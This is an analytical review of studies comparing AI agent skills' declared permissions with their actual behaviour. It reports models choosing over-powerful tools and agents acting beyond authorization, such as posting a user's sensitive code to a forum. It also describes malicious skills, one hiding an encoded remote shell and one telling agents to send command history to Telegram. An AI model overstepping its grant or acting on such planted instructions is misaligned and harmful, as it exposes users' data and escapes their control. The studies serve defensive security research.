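*Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues, 2022) examined 1,759 iPhone apps, about a fifth of which had a label saying that they collected no data. Roughly four in five of those apps contained code from a tracking company, and about two-thirds contacted a known tracking service the first time someone opened them. Some of the labels may still have been accurate, because an app can include tracking code without using it, and Apple doesn't count data as collected if the developer keeps it only long enough to answer a request. But it is hard to believe that this exception covers all the apps that contacted trackers.

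The Mozilla Foundation's *See No Evil* (2023) compared the Data safety entries of 40 popular Android apps with their privacy policies. It rated 16 apps as poor, 15 as needing improvement and six as acceptable. The other three had no entry. In the worst cases, the policy described collecting or sharing data that the store entry left out. Like the Alexa study, it compared two texts by the same developer, so it could miss an app whose entry and policy were both wrong. Some of the differences came from Google's definitions, which don't count certain transfers to other companies as sharing.

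Some mistakes in privacy labels make an app look worse than it is. Li, Reiman and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Challenges for Developers to Create Accurate Privacy Labels*, watched 12 iPhone developers fill in labels for their own apps. Some left out data that their apps collected, and others listed data that they didn't. Many misunderstood Apple's terms or didn't know what the code they had taken from other companies did. The sample is too small to establish which mistake is more common, but it shows that developers can file false labels without meaning to deceive anyone.

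Copying also causes problems, because a privacy policy that fits one skill may not cover everything another accesses. Edu and colleagues found 24 privacy policies that were each shared by unrelated Alexa developers, 54 developers in all. Two Alexa skills linked to Amazon's general policy, which covered the postal code that one requested but only partly covered the other's access to the user's lists. Agent skill authors who copy a header from someone else's skill run the same risk.

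### What depends on enforcement

Pandey and colleagues argue that enforcement led app developers to request more permissions than they needed. The history mostly supports this, but their Alexa example doesn't. The comparison below uses Claude Code in its default mode, with no user-added rules.

| Mistake in the declaration | Android permissions | Privacy labels | `allowed-tools` in Claude Code |
| - | - | - | - |
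| Leaves out access that the software uses | The feature fails | Nothing changes | The user may see a prompt |
| Lists access that the software doesn't use | The app holds access it doesn't need | The app looks more intrusive than it is | Claude stops asking before using that tool |

Some of the incentives differ between privacy labels and skills. An app developer may lose customers by admitting to tracking, and so may gain by omitting it. A skill author who leaves the shell off `allowed-tools` gains very little, and the skill's users may have to approve more prompts. Authors who omit it are more likely to have not known about the field, or not bothered with it, than to be hiding something. A registry that treats every omission as dishonest would probably accuse many people who were only careless.

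Enforcement also determines how much a reader can learn from an inaccurate declaration. An Android manifest that listed unnecessary permissions was still useful to a cautious reader, because an app that didn't list the camera couldn't operate it directly. A missing entry in a skill's header gives no such assurance, even if most skill authors are more careful than Android developers were.

Trimming the list also achieves less for a skill. Bartel's team wanted to reduce access, but deleting an unused entry from `allowed-tools` doesn't do that, though it may bring back a permission prompt.

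Whether or not a platform enforces declarations, developers also copy text that doesn't fit their software, misread permission names, and forget to update declarations when they change the code. Better documentation would help with all of these problems, and so would a tool that drafts the declaration from the code, since developers wouldn't have to guess.

Such a tool would be harder to build for skills than for Android. Stowaway could match calls to a fixed set of system functions against 134 permissions, and it still had trouble with apps that determined which functions to call only while running. A skill can contain a script in any language, a shell command that starts another program, or an English sentence telling the agent to "send the report to the team". No official map links that sentence to a permission. The agent might use email, a chat service or a command-line program, depending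 on what the user has installed, so a researcher checking the skill's declaration has to decide which of those to count.

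## Do skills do what their declarations say?

Skills mostly do not match their declarations. About one skill in eight lists any tools. Pandey and colleagues compared 770 of those lists with the packages they came from, and only 166 matched. Researchers who check skills against their whole descriptions, not just their tool lists, also find mismatches in most skills. Many of these mismatches look like careless documentation, and some concern details that would hardly matter to a user.

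### Comparing two sets

*Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2026) compares the capabilities a skill declares with those it actually has. A capability is under-declared if the skill has it but doesn't declare it, and over-declared if the skill declares it but doesn't have it. The declaration is accurate if there are no capabilities of either kind.

For report-upload, taking the tool list as the declaration:

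- D = {read files, write files}
- A = {read files, run shell commands, read credentials, send data}
- A − D = {run shell commands, read credentials, send data}
- D − A = {write files}

If the declaration also includes the skill's description, which mentions the upload, then the upload moves from A − D into D. For any skill, counting more text as part of the declaration can only add to D, so it can only reduce under-declaration and increase over-declaration. Two teams that count different text could therefore examine the same skills, make no errors, and still disagree about whether under-declaration or over-declaration is more common.

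Errors in estimating A can also make accurate declarations look wrong. Researchers estimate A from the package because nobody can watch everything a skill might do. If they miss a capability that the author declared, the author will seem to have over-declared. If they count a shell command that the instructions only show as an example, the author will seem to have under-declared.

### How many skills list their tools?

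In *From Registry to Repository*, Gao, Baltes and colleagues (2026) examined skills related to software engineering, including 13,206 from the skills.sh registry with at least 20 installs each and 16,244 from ordinary software projects on GitHub. The `allowed-tools` field appeared in 15% of the registry skills and 12% of the project skills. Pandey and colleagues found the field in 12.7% of the 6,061 headers that their software could read, with rates of 17.7% on ClawHub and 9.9% on skillsmp.

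The `compatibility` field, where an author could say that a skill needs the internet, is even rarer. Gao and colleagues found it in 4% of the registry skills and 3% of the project skills.

Tool lists can be much more common in a collection with one main author. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) describes a library of 163 skills for researchers, 131 of them written by the library's makers. Of the 100 skills that have a tool list, 99 list file reading, 94 a shell, 92 file writing and 78 file editing. Lists this similar may come from a shared template rather than from a decision about each skill. The paper warns against assuming that the other 63 skills need no tools.

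*We scanned 17,000 Claude Code skills. 39% run shell commands* (June 2026), by the makers of skil-lock, a tool for tracking changes to skills, found shell commands in 6,615 of 17,065 skills (38.8%), but only 690 skills (4.0%) listed `Bash` under `allowed-tools`. Even if all 690 were among the 6,615, about nine in ten skills with shell commands didn't list `Bash`.

The sample came mostly from the first 500 results of a GitHub search, and more than a quarter of the skills were copies of others. The scan took commands from scripts and from code blocks in the instructions. It would miss an instruction written as an ordinary sentence, such as "run the tests", and it could count a command the agent never has reason to run. But the gap between 38.8% and 4.0% is too large for these problems to explain.

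Most of that gap comes from authors who don't use the field at all. Since the field only pre-approves tools, an author who leaves out `Bash` hasn't claimed that the skill avoids the shell. The 4% figure is therefore good evidence that users can't find out about shell access by reading headers, but not that authors are dishonest.

### Checking 770 tool lists

Pandey and colleagues scanned 6,309 listings from 2,392 publishers between 28 July and 25 August 2026. They took 3,947 from skillsmp and 2,362 from ClawHub. They left out the most popular listings, which already get scrutiny, and those that hardly anyone used. Their comparison had three stages.

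1. A Claude model read every file in the package and named the capabilities it found evidence of. Its answers used 70 different labels, which the researchers grouped into 11 kinds of capability.
2. An agent ran the skill in a sandbox while software recorded its processes, tool calls and network connections. The researchers did this for all but three listings.
3. For the listings with a tool list, the researchers compared the list with the capabilities from the first stage. They used only the five kinds that both could express, which excluded credentials and environment variables.

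Half of all listings showed evidence of shell access. The model found file reading in 35%, file writing and network access in 31% each, and access to credentials in 13%.

The 770 listings with a tool list divide as follows:

| The tool list | Listings | Share |
| - | - | - |
| Matches the package | 166 | 22% |
| Leaves something out | 300 | 39% |
| Includes something extra | 147 | 19% |
| Does both | 157 | 20% |

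In total, 457 listings under-declared and 304 over-declared. The report-upload skill would belong in the last row.

Of the 6,061 readable listings, 2.7% had an accurate tool list. The rest were not necessarily all misleading, since three in ten listings in the full sample had no capability that the researchers considered elevated, and a skill that only gives advice about prose style has little to declare.

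#### Which capabilities authors get wrong

Skill authors most often failed to declare shell commands and network access. The permissions they declared unnecessarily were most often for reading files and, less often, for directing other agents. Pandey and colleagues suggest that skill authors request too much of the access that is easy to name, such as reading a file, and overlook less concrete kinds, such as making an outbound connection.

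The way tools work may also explain some of this. An agent often has to read a skill's own reference documents, so an author could sensibly list `Read` for a skill that never touches the user's files. An entry such as `Bash(curl *)` names the shell, but curl transfers data over a network. Researchers who expect a separate network entry would count its absence as an omission, although the author has disclosed the network use to anyone who knows curl.

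#### ClawHub and skillsmp

Skills on ClawHub were nearly twice as likely as those on skillsmp to include a tool list, but 88% of ClawHub's lists were incomplete, compared with 31% of skillsmp's. Ranking the two registries by how many of their skills have declarations would therefore put the one with less accurate declarations first.

Pandey and colleagues don't establish why the rates differ so much. One plausible reason is that ClawHub skills do more and so have more to leave out. By the study's measure, 66% of ClawHub listings carried some risk, compared with 39% on skillsmp, a difference the researchers attribute partly to skillsmp having more prose-only listings. ClawHub also has its own fields for required programs and environment variables, and an author who listed curl there might have seen no need to repeat it under `allowed-tools`.

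A few publishers could also have affected the rates. One publisher had 266 listings in the sample, while the typical publisher had one. If a prolific publisher used the same accurate header in every listing, publishers in general would look more careful.

#### How far to trust the result

The sandbox runs seem to support the main finding. Among the listings with a tool list, 91 used at least one of the comparable capabilities during their run, and 54 of those used one they hadn't declared. That is 59%, the same as the under-declaration rate from reading the packages.

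The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because most skills ran only once, with no comparison run in which the agent worked without the skill. In a smaller group with comparison runs, the agent used the shell every time even without the skill, so some of the 54 apparent omissions may have come from the testing agent. A single run also reveals little of what a package can do. Half of the listings appeared capable of using a shell, but the researchers saw only about one in twelve do so.

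The 59% therefore depends on labels that a model produced, and the study gives no error rate for them. People read 140 listings in full, but to find malicious skills that the scanner had missed, not to check the capabilities it reported. Metano Labs, where three of the authors work, built and operates the scanner. The company hasn't released the scan reports, and no outside group has evaluated the system. An independent team might well get a different figure, although the error would have to be very large for most of the declared lists to be accurate.

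### Checking the whole description

Wu and colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks crawled the OpenClaw registry in early 2026 and analyzed 49,943 skills, whether or not they had a tool list. Their method, behavioral integrity verification (BIV), counts a skill's description and other metadata as declarations. It covers 29 capabilities in seven groups: network, files, running programs, environment variables, encoding, credentials, and instructions that manipulate the agent.

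BIV builds the two sets separately.

1. **Structured declarations.** A program reads the header and any other structured files, and adds the capabilities it finds there to D.
2. **Written declarations.** A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the descriptive text and adds the capabilities that it mentions.
3. **Code.** Other programs analyze the scripts and add what they find to A. For Python, they can follow data from one function to another, for example from an environment variable to a network request. For JavaScript and shell scripts, they search for known patterns within a single file.
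4. **Instructions.** The language model reads the instructions and adds the capabilities that they call for.
5. **Filtering.** The model has to support each capability with a quotation, and software discards the claim if the quotation isn't in the skill. This removes 5.7% of the model's claims. Other filters reject answers that merely repeat the list of categories, and high-risk claims without relevant words nearby.
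6. **Comparison.** Any capability that is in only one of the sets becomes a *deviation*.

The program that reads headers would list file reading and writing as report-upload's declared capabilities, and the model should add network access from the description. The package reads files, runs a shell command and makes a network request. BIV has separate entries for reading an environment variable, reading a credential and transmitting one, so the undisclosed token could produce three deviations. The number of deviations may therefore differ from the number of things an author forgot to mention.

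#### 80% or 91%

BIV found 250,706 deviations, about five per skill. Wu and colleagues usually report that 80.0% of skills had at least one, but a footnote gives 91.0%. The lower figure is based on skill names rather than individual skills, and it excludes the roughly one-third of deviations that the researchers' software did not group with similar ones. Those deviations are still mismatches, so 91.0% is the better measure of how many skills had one.

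Both figures are based on a strict standard. Encoding is one of the seven groups, so a skill that compresses a file without mentioning it is counted as having a deviation. Few authors would think to mention compression in a short description, and few users would want it included.

The researchers also tested the extraction. Two people examined 150 deviations and judged whether the evidence showed that the skill had the claimed capability. Both reached a definite answer on 122 of them, and they supported between 88% and 98% of those claims, depending on how one counts their disagreements. Two language models that had played no part in the extraction checked a sample of 69 skills. One confirmed 74% of the claimed capabilities and the other 49%. The researchers estimate that BIV finds only 65% to 70% of the capabilities that skills have.

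Even the harshest of these results would not mean that most skills match their declarations. Skills average five deviations each, so many would still have at least one if half of all deviations were removed. The total of 250,706 deviations is much less certain.

### Carelessness or attack?

Wu and colleagues attribute 81.1% of the 163,754 deviations they classified to developer oversight and 18.9% to adversarial intent. They assigned 46% of the labels using fifteen fixed rules and the rest using a language model that processed all of a skill's deviations together. They didn't label most of the ungrouped deviations.

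These labels are predictions based on the package. The researchers didn't ask authors what they intended, and the human check didn't cover the intent labels. The oversight total includes 8,004 deviations that the classifier labeled ambiguous. Without them, the split is 80.1% to 19.9%.

The rules give reasons for doubt in both directions. One labels a deviation credential theft if the skill combines credentials with an outbound network connection. Report-upload seems to fit that rule, although it only sends a token to the service it was written for. BIV doesn't record where data goes, so it can't distinguish a skill that logs in to its own service from one that sends the user's password to a thief. The largest group of deviations, 11,870 undisclosed transmissions of credentials, could include many ordinary logins.

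Another rule assigns low-risk over-declarations to oversight. This is reasonable, since an attacker gains little by declaring a capability that isn't there, but it raises the oversight percentage. About 99,000 of the grouped deviations were under-declarations. If all the adversarial labels belonged to those, about 31% of under-declarations would be adversarial, not 18.9%. The higher figure is more useful to a registry operator judging how suspicious an undisclosed capability is, though it may count many legitimate logins as adversarial.

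The share of undeclared behavior labeled adversarial also varies by capability. The classifier applied that label to 96% of undeclared instructions to manipulate the agent, 56% of undeclared credential access, and 10% of undeclared file access. The ranking is more believable than the exact percentages, since a skill has few innocent reasons to tell an agent to hide something from the user.

*Trust No Skill*, an article by Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, Unit 42, presents the split more confidently, describing the deviations as "traced to developer oversight" or to adversarial intent. However, it later acknowledges that the flagged skills are candidates for review, not confirmed attacks. The article also promotes the company's security products.

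#### Using mismatches to detect malicious skills

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the comparison helps find malicious skills. Their detector uses a language model to classify each skill as safe or unsafe, based on the skill itself and BIV's evidence. If the evidence reaches a high level of risk, a fixed rule labels the skill malicious even if the model classified it as safe.

One skill in the test was described as a presentation editor and declared only file access. A line in a long JavaScript file contained encoded text that, once decoded, gave a remote attacker control of a shell on the user's computer. The decoded code tried to connect every 30 seconds. The language model classified the skill as safe, but the override caught it because BIV had found undeclared decoding and code execution on that line.

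The detector scored 0.949 on F1, a measure that is high only when a detector finds most of the malicious skills and raises few false alarms. The test set had 404 malicious skills and 502 benign ones. But the researchers had generated 360 of the malicious ones themselves, using methods from two earlier benchmarks. The results on real malicious skills were much worse:

| Method | Real malicious skills found, of 44 | False alarms, of 410 benign skills |
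| - | - | - |
| BIV with a language model | 28 | 10 |
| The same model without BIV | 14 | 2 |
| A rule-based scanner | 17 | 68 |

BIV found twice as many malicious skills as the model did, which suggests that comparing declarations with packages helps detect them. It still missed more than a third. At a similar false alarm rate, it would wrongly flag about 1,200 skills in a registry of 50,000 mostly benign ones. The sample of 44 malicious skills is small because most of the known ones had disappeared from the internet before the researchers could download them.

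### Promises the code doesn't keep

A skill's description can also be wrong about features that have nothing to do with access permissions. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks*, describe a charting skill that is documented as laying out the same data the same way every time. The code doesn't fix the random starting positions, so the layout can vary.

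Researchers examined 488 skills from GitHub and confirmed at least one inconsistency in 67.4% of them. They defined inconsistency broadly, including documents that contradict each other and instructions that don't suit the environment the skill needs. Among skills that came with scripts or other resources, the rate was 86%.

These errors can matter because the agent reads the documentation and acts on it. Fan and colleagues built 49 tasks around real inconsistencies, then gave three models either the original skill or a copy with only that inconsistency repaired. The repair raised Claude Haiku 4.5's average score from 0.74 to 0.88, on a scale where 1 means passing every check. DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved only from 0.87 to 0.89. Both models nearly always read the faulty skill, but DeepSeek was more likely to work around the problem. The researchers designed the tasks to trigger the errors,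 so the experiment shows that a false statement can lower performance, but not how often one causes trouble in normal use.

In *SkillConsist*, two human reviewers read each of the 500 most-downloaded skills on ClawHub, and a third settled disagreements. They found 259 of the skills (52%) inconsistent. That is high for such popular skills, but well below the 91% that Wu and colleagues found across the whole registry.

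### Why the rates differ

| Study | What counts as the declaration | Skills compared | Share with a mismatch |
| - | - | - | - |
| Pandey and colleagues | The `allowed-tools` list | 770 that had one | 78% |
| Wu and colleagues | Structured metadata and descriptive text | 49,943 | 80% or 91% |
| *SkillConsist* | Anything the skill claims to provide | 500 popular ones on ClawHub | 52% |
| Fan and colleagues | The skill's documentation | 488 on GitHub | 67% |

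The 78% and 80% are probably close by coincidence, because the two studies compared different things. Pandey and colleagues excluded every skill without a tool list and compared five kinds of capability. Wu and colleagues included skills without a list and compared 29 kinds. If an author had never heard of `allowed-tools`, Pandey and colleagues would have excluded the skill, but it could easily fail Wu and colleagues' comparison because of a vague description.

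The two ClawHub figures probably differ largely because the studies compare declarations with behavior at different levels of detail. *SkillConsist* lets a brief statement cover several connected steps, so a reviewer could accept "uploads a finished report" as a description of opening the file, running the script and making the connection. BIV would treat running the script as a separate capability that the skill's author should have mentioned. The *SkillConsist* reviewers counted only behavior that returns something to the agent or affects something outside the package. Popular skills may also have better documentation.

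Both approaches are valid. Someone deciding whether a skill is what it claims to be wants the reviewer's reading, while someone setting up a sandbox needs to know that the skill uses the shell, even if the description implies it. But a claim such as "80% of skills misrepresent what they do" would be misleading, because it equates unmentioned file compression with an unmentioned password upload.

### Have skills reversed the old pattern?

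Developers of phone apps and browser extensions tended to request more access than they used. Pandey and colleagues argue that the reverse is true of skills, since 457 of the lists they checked left something out and 304 included something extra. Their argument holds for some kinds of skill, but for others it fails or at least lacks good evidence.

Roughly 340 of the 457 under-declaring listings are on ClawHub, and about 117 are on skillsmp. The study doesn't give over-declaration rates for each marketplace, but its totals imply a minimum for skillsmp. Across both marketplaces, 147 listings over-declared without under-declaring. ClawHub had fewer than 50 listings that didn't under-declare, so at least 100 or so of the 147 must have been on skillsmp. Any skillsmp listings that did both would add to that number. Over-declaration may therefore be at least as common as under-declaration on skillsmp.

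In the much larger BIV dataset, under-declarations made up only a small majority of the deviations, 135,187 of 250,706 (54%). The other 115,519 were over-declarations. The split differs sharply between skills that contain code and skills that consist only of instructions. The figures below follow from the totals that Wu and colleagues give for each kind of evidence.

| | Under-declarations | Over-declarations |
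| - | - | - |
| Skills with code | 93,744 | 43,477 |
| Skills with only instructions | 41,443 | 72,042 |

In skills with code, omissions are more than twice as common as over-declarations. In skills with only instructions, over-declarations again seem to be more common. But the count of 72,042 over-declarations in the bottom row is the least well-supported figure in the table, because it relies on a model's reading of prose and the human check didn't cover it. For example, a skill's description might offer to summarize the user's spreadsheets, while its instructions explain only what makes a good summary and never mention opening a file. BIV could record file reading as declared but unused, even though the agent has to open a spreadsheet to summarize it.

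Wu and colleagues count descriptive text as part of the declaration, so their D is larger than a tool list would be, which pushes their results toward over-declaration. Omissions were still slightly more common, which is stronger evidence for the reversal than the 54% alone.

*SkillConsist* seems to be strong evidence for the opposite. Across its 633 packages, including 133 from a benchmark of attacks on agents, reviewers recorded 218 cases of declared behavior that the skill didn't implement, only 41 of implemented behavior that it didn't declare, and 183 direct conflicts. The benchmark accounted for 89 inconsistencies of all kinds, so at least 129 of the 218 unimplemented behaviors were in ClawHub skills. But a missing feature isn't a request for unnecessary access. An author who advertises an export option that doesn't work, as in the charting example, has promised too much without asking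 for any permission.

Fan and colleagues list 250 over-promises and one under-promise among the GitHub skills. These totals don't show which is more common, because the researchers had set their software to suppress under-promises, which they considered mostly harmless.

The reversal is therefore most convincing for tool lists on ClawHub and for skills that contain code, though even there authors still ask for too much. Among authors who provided a tool list, 39% included something the package didn't appear to use, compared with about a third of Android apps in the best-known study. The two methods differ too much for a precise comparison, but skill authors don't look any more restrained than app developers were, and they also leave things out.

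## Do skills use more access than the task needs?

About one in ten skills uses more access than the task needs for at least some requests, according to *SkillScope*, which examined tens of thousands of skills. Agents also choose powerful tools when weaker ones would do, sometimes against a skill's instructions. An accurate declaration doesn't prevent either problem, because the skill's author writes it before anyone knows what the user will ask for.

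### One upload, two requests

Even with a corrected header, report-upload would send the quarterly report to an outside service whether the user asked to share it or only to read it. *SkillScope* calls an action over-privileged for a request if it is *unauthorized* or *unnecessary*. An action is unauthorized if the request doesn't cover what the agent did, the data it used, where it sent the data, or the side effects. It is unnecessary if the agent could have completed the task without it. The paper considers only actions that matter for security, such as reading sensitive data, sending data out, running commands and making lasting changes.

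Here is how the definition would apply to sending the report:

| Situation | Authorized | Necessary | Over-privileged |
| - | - | - | - |
| The user asks to share the report | Yes | Yes | No |
| The user asks to read the report | No | No | Yes |
| The user asks for a summary, and the skill can only produce one by sending the report to an outside service | No | Yes | Yes |
| The user asks to share the report, and the script sends it twice | Yes | Not the second time | Yes, the second time |

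The last row shows how strict the definition is, since a redundant upload to a service the user chose does little harm. The definition is also based only on the current request, but a user who set up automatic sharing last month may want every report sent without asking each time.

The researchers' main real-world example is harder to excuse. A skill called deep-work tracks periods of concentrated work and draws a heatmap of them. A request such as "show my deep work graph for the last 7 days" requires only local records, but the skill also instructs the agent to send the report to someone on the messaging service Telegram, and to collect and send out computer identifiers, network settings and command history.

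### Removing an action and running the task again

*From Procedures to Permissions* points out that a record of what an agent opened doesn't show what it needed to open. To test whether a suspicious action was needed, SkillScope's software removes it and repeats the task.

1. **Graph.** The software breaks the skill into individual actions, each with an operation and an object, such as "send" and "report". It parses the scripts and uses a language model to help interpret the instructions. Links between actions record their order, any conditions, the movement of data, and the points where an instruction calls a script.
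2. **Screening.** The model, GPT-5.1, compares each action with the skill's stated purpose. It keeps the actions that seem out of place, along with those that could be proper or improper depending on the request.
3. **Tasks.** For each suspicious action, the software finds paths through the graph that lead to it, and the model writes a user request to match each path. If the task needs a file or a code repository, the software creates a small dummy one.
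4. **Replay.** An agent carries out the request twice in an isolated environment, once with the original skill and once with the action removed or disabled.
5. **Judgment.** The model decides whether the request authorized the action. It also compares the two runs to see whether the second still did what the user asked, even if the output differs slightly.

With deep-work, the agent should still be able to draw the heatmap after the software removes the Telegram step. The step is therefore unnecessary for that request, and nothing in the request authorizes it. If the user had asked to send the heatmap to a colleague on Telegram, removing the step would have made the task fail.

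### How common is it?

The researchers first tested the software on 200 skills that people had labeled by hand, half of them over-privileged. It correctly flagged 95 of the 100 over-privileged skills and wrongly flagged six of the others. Its *precision*, the share of flagged skills that really were over-privileged, was 95 out of 101, or 94.06%. Its *recall*, the share of over-privileged skills that it found, was 95%. F1 combines the two:

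F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 94.53%

Precision depends on how common the problem is in the test set, so the score doesn't carry over directly to a registry where most skills are fine.

The researchers then ran the software on 68,312 skills from ClawHub and skillsmp. It found suspicious actions in 8,328 and confirmed over-privilege in 6,590, or 9.6% of all the skills. If it wrongly flagged 6% of acceptable skills here too, about 3,900 of the 6,590 would be false alarms, and the true share of over-privileged skills would be about 4%.

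A manual audit suggests the false alarm rate was much lower. Reviewers examined 300 flagged skills and confirmed 282, or 94% after adjusting for how the researchers chose the sample. But the reviewers saw the software's evidence and explanations, which may have influenced them. They also examined only flagged skills, so the audit can't show how many the software missed.

Differences between the two collections may explain part of the gap. Skills in the large collection averaged 1.1 actions each, compared with 10.6 for the hand-labeled skills, so they gave the software far fewer chances to make a mistake. The software may also have overlooked more actions in the large collection.

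The 9.6% includes any skill that overstepped on even one generated task, however rarely a real user would request that task. The software wrote 16,743 tasks and found over-privilege in 7,033 of them (42%), but it designed every task to reach a suspicious action, so this doesn't mean that 42% of ordinary requests lead to excessive access. The software also had trouble creating test conditions for skills that log in to outside services, so it may have missed over-privilege in those skills.

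Using a different model as the judge would probably also have changed the total considerably. Of the 230 action-task pairs that people considered acceptable in the hand-labeled set, GPT-5.1 wrongly called 33 over-privileged, Claude Sonnet 4.6 called 23, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite called 70. The study is strong evidence that thousands of published skills can overstep a plausible request, but weaker evidence for the exact figure of 9.6%.

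Most of the excess access came from written instructions. Among the 6,590 skills, 5,092 had over-privileged actions only in their instructions, and 1,498 had some in their code. A scanner that examined only scripts would have missed about three-quarters of these skills.

### Rewriting the skill

*SkillScope* also rewrites skills so that an action happens only when the user's request calls for it. The software does this by adding conditions to SKILL.md. In the Telegram example, the new condition allows the agent to send the report only if the user explicitly asks to send or sync it to Telegram. If a script mixes necessary and unnecessary actions, a model splits it into separate scripts, and the instructions specify when the agent should use each.

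The 95 correctly flagged skills produced 472 over-privileged actions across the test tasks before rewriting and 54 afterward, a reduction of 88.56%. An action counts once for each task in which it was excessive. Thirteen of the skills still produced at least one over-privileged action after rewriting.

The agent could still complete all 249 legitimate tasks with the rewritten skills. When the researchers deleted the over-privileged actions instead, it completed only 144, because one request may need an action that is excessive for another.

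The researchers appear to have used the same tasks to write the conditions and to test them, so the reduction could be smaller for new requests. The conditions are also only instructions that the agent can overlook. Some of the remaining failures happened because other text in the skill distracted the agent from the new condition. The rewritten skills worked about as well in four commercial agents, where 27 to 38 of the original 279 over-privileged actions remained.

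### Agents that choose too much

In the deep-work example, the skill tells the agent to overstep. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *FORTIS*, tested whether models also do so on their own. They created 60 skills and 174 tools for email, online shopping and file management, and ranked them at five levels of privilege, from viewing basic information to bulk and administrative control. The models could see descriptions of the skills and tools but not their levels. There were two tests:

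- **Choosing a skill.** The model received a request and short descriptions of 20 skills, and had to name one. It passed if it chose the least powerful skill that could do the job. There were 600 requests.
- **Choosing tools.** The model received a request, the full text of an assigned skill and every tool in that domain. It had to list the tools it would call, and the researchers compared its list with the smallest low-privilege set that would work. There were 1,543 requests.

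The models only stated their choices, and no tools ran. The table lists excessive choices separately from empty or unreadable answers. Its averages for choosing a skill are calculated from the domain results.

| Model | Skill too powerful | No usable skill choice | Tools outside the reference set | No usable tool choice |
| - | - | - | - | - |
| GPT-5.5 | 30.5% | 20.7% | 47.9% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.7% | 0% | 43.8% | 22.8% |
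| GPT-5.4-mini | 45.5% | 0% | 58.8% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.3% | 0% | 56.0% | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.5% | 0% | 47.2% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.2% | 0% | 47.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.7% | 0% | 61.2% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.6-Max | 38.5% | 0% | 45.0% | 0.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.2% | 8.7% | 46.1% | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.5% | 0% | 48.6% | 4.4% |

Li and colleagues mainly report a "fail rate" that adds the two kinds of failure together. GPT-5.4 had the highest fail rate for choosing tools, at 66.6%, but it made the fewest excessive choices, and many of its failures were unusable answers. For choosing a skill, GPT-5.5 had the second-highest fail rate but the lowest rate of excessive choices.

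When the request made the necessary access clear, the models failed to choose a suitable skill 3.3% to 16.7% of the time. They failed 75.3% to 87.3% of the time when the wording hinted at a broader job than the user needed.

Models also chose broader tools for convenience. One request was for the number of unread emails, any newsletters and a list of folders. The assigned skill allowed only a limited view of the mailbox, and the suitable counting tool required a folder and an account. The model chose `inbox_summary`, which covers the whole mailbox and requires no details. When broader tools needed less information, fail rates ranged from 75.0% to 97.8%.

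Some of the reference answers are debatable. One user asked for an urgent email with high priority. The model chose the tool that could set a priority, and the researchers marked this as excessive because the assigned skill covered only a simpler tool without that option. By SkillScope's definition, the choice could be acceptable, since the user had asked for high priority.

In the shopping domain, no model matched the reference set of tools more than 2.2% of the time. That may reflect the reference answers as much as the models. The scoring also counts any tool outside the reference set as over-privilege, even if it is no more powerful than the tools in the set. Two of the researchers checked 200 requests and initially agreed on 193, but they were reviewing their own benchmark.

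### Why other tests give different rates

Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose excessive tools 56% of the time in that benchmark but only 2.6% of the time in another, from *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026). The second benchmark gave models three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, all able to complete the task, and measured how often they used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones. Six of the 11 models did so in more than 30% of the 544 scenarios.

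The tools' names and descriptions probably explain much of the difference. One of the powerful tools in this second benchmark is called `direct_db_manager_override` and is described as bypassing checks. A cautious model has good reason to avoid it, whereas `inbox_summary` sounds harmless.

Yang and colleagues also made each ordinary tool fail the first time a model called it, as if a server were briefly unavailable. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only five scenarios. In 13 more, it switched to one after one ordinary tool failed, and in another 35, it switched after two failed. An agent may therefore use a broader tool when a narrow one fails, even if its skill lists a suitable narrow tool.

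Vague requests have a similar effect. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *OverAct*, wrote precise, moderate and vague versions of the same requests for private information, such as a bank balance. Models called almost exactly the necessary tools for precise requests, and about 2.7 times as many for vague ones. The researchers judged necessity only by what the user literally asked for. They acknowledge that the user may want more and that an employer's rules may permit something different. Any rate of over-privilege therefore depends on which standard a study uses.

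Agents also overstep when they carry out tasks, not just when they choose tools. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, on 286 tasks. The models did something the user hadn't authorized in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. In one such run, the user had asked for help with a programming error and allowed the agent to consult a forum. The agent solved the problem but also posted sensitive code there from the user's account.

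The researchers built the tasks around documented cases of agents overstepping, so their conclusion that users can expect overstepping in one out of every five tasks goes too far. Agents overstepped less often when they asked the user a question before finishing than when they didn't (14.0% of runs compared with 21.6%). This doesn't prove that asking prevented overstepping, but an agent that asks before posting gives the user a chance to refuse.

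### What could a manifest say?

It isn't always clear whether the skill or the agent is responsible for the extra access. Deep-work explicitly tells the agent to send the Telegram message, so removing that line should stop it. The agent that chose `inbox_summary` had instructions to stay within narrower limits, so rewriting the skill might not help. Skills that tell the agent to gather "sufficient context" fall between these cases, because the author sets no limit and the agent decides how many files to read.

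A manifest that users see at installation could express more than today's `allowed-tools`, but it would still describe the skill rather than the request:

| Problem | What a manifest could say | What it couldn't settle |
| - | - | - |
| The skill sends a report that the user only wanted to read | The skill sends reports to a named service, and only if the user asks | Whether the user has asked this time |
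| A vague instruction leads the agent to read unrelated files | The skill needs one particular folder | Which files in the folder matter for this task |
| The agent uses a mailbox-wide tool to count unread emails | A narrower tool is available | Which tool the agent will choose |

A skill's declared permissions have to cover everything it might reasonably do. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) observes that permissions broad enough for all supported tasks will often exceed what any one task requires. Naming the tools more precisely doesn't solve this. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) notes that the meaning of a command depends on its arguments and the current state of the system. For example, a command that deletes a folder may remove temporary files in one session and the user's only copy of a report in another.

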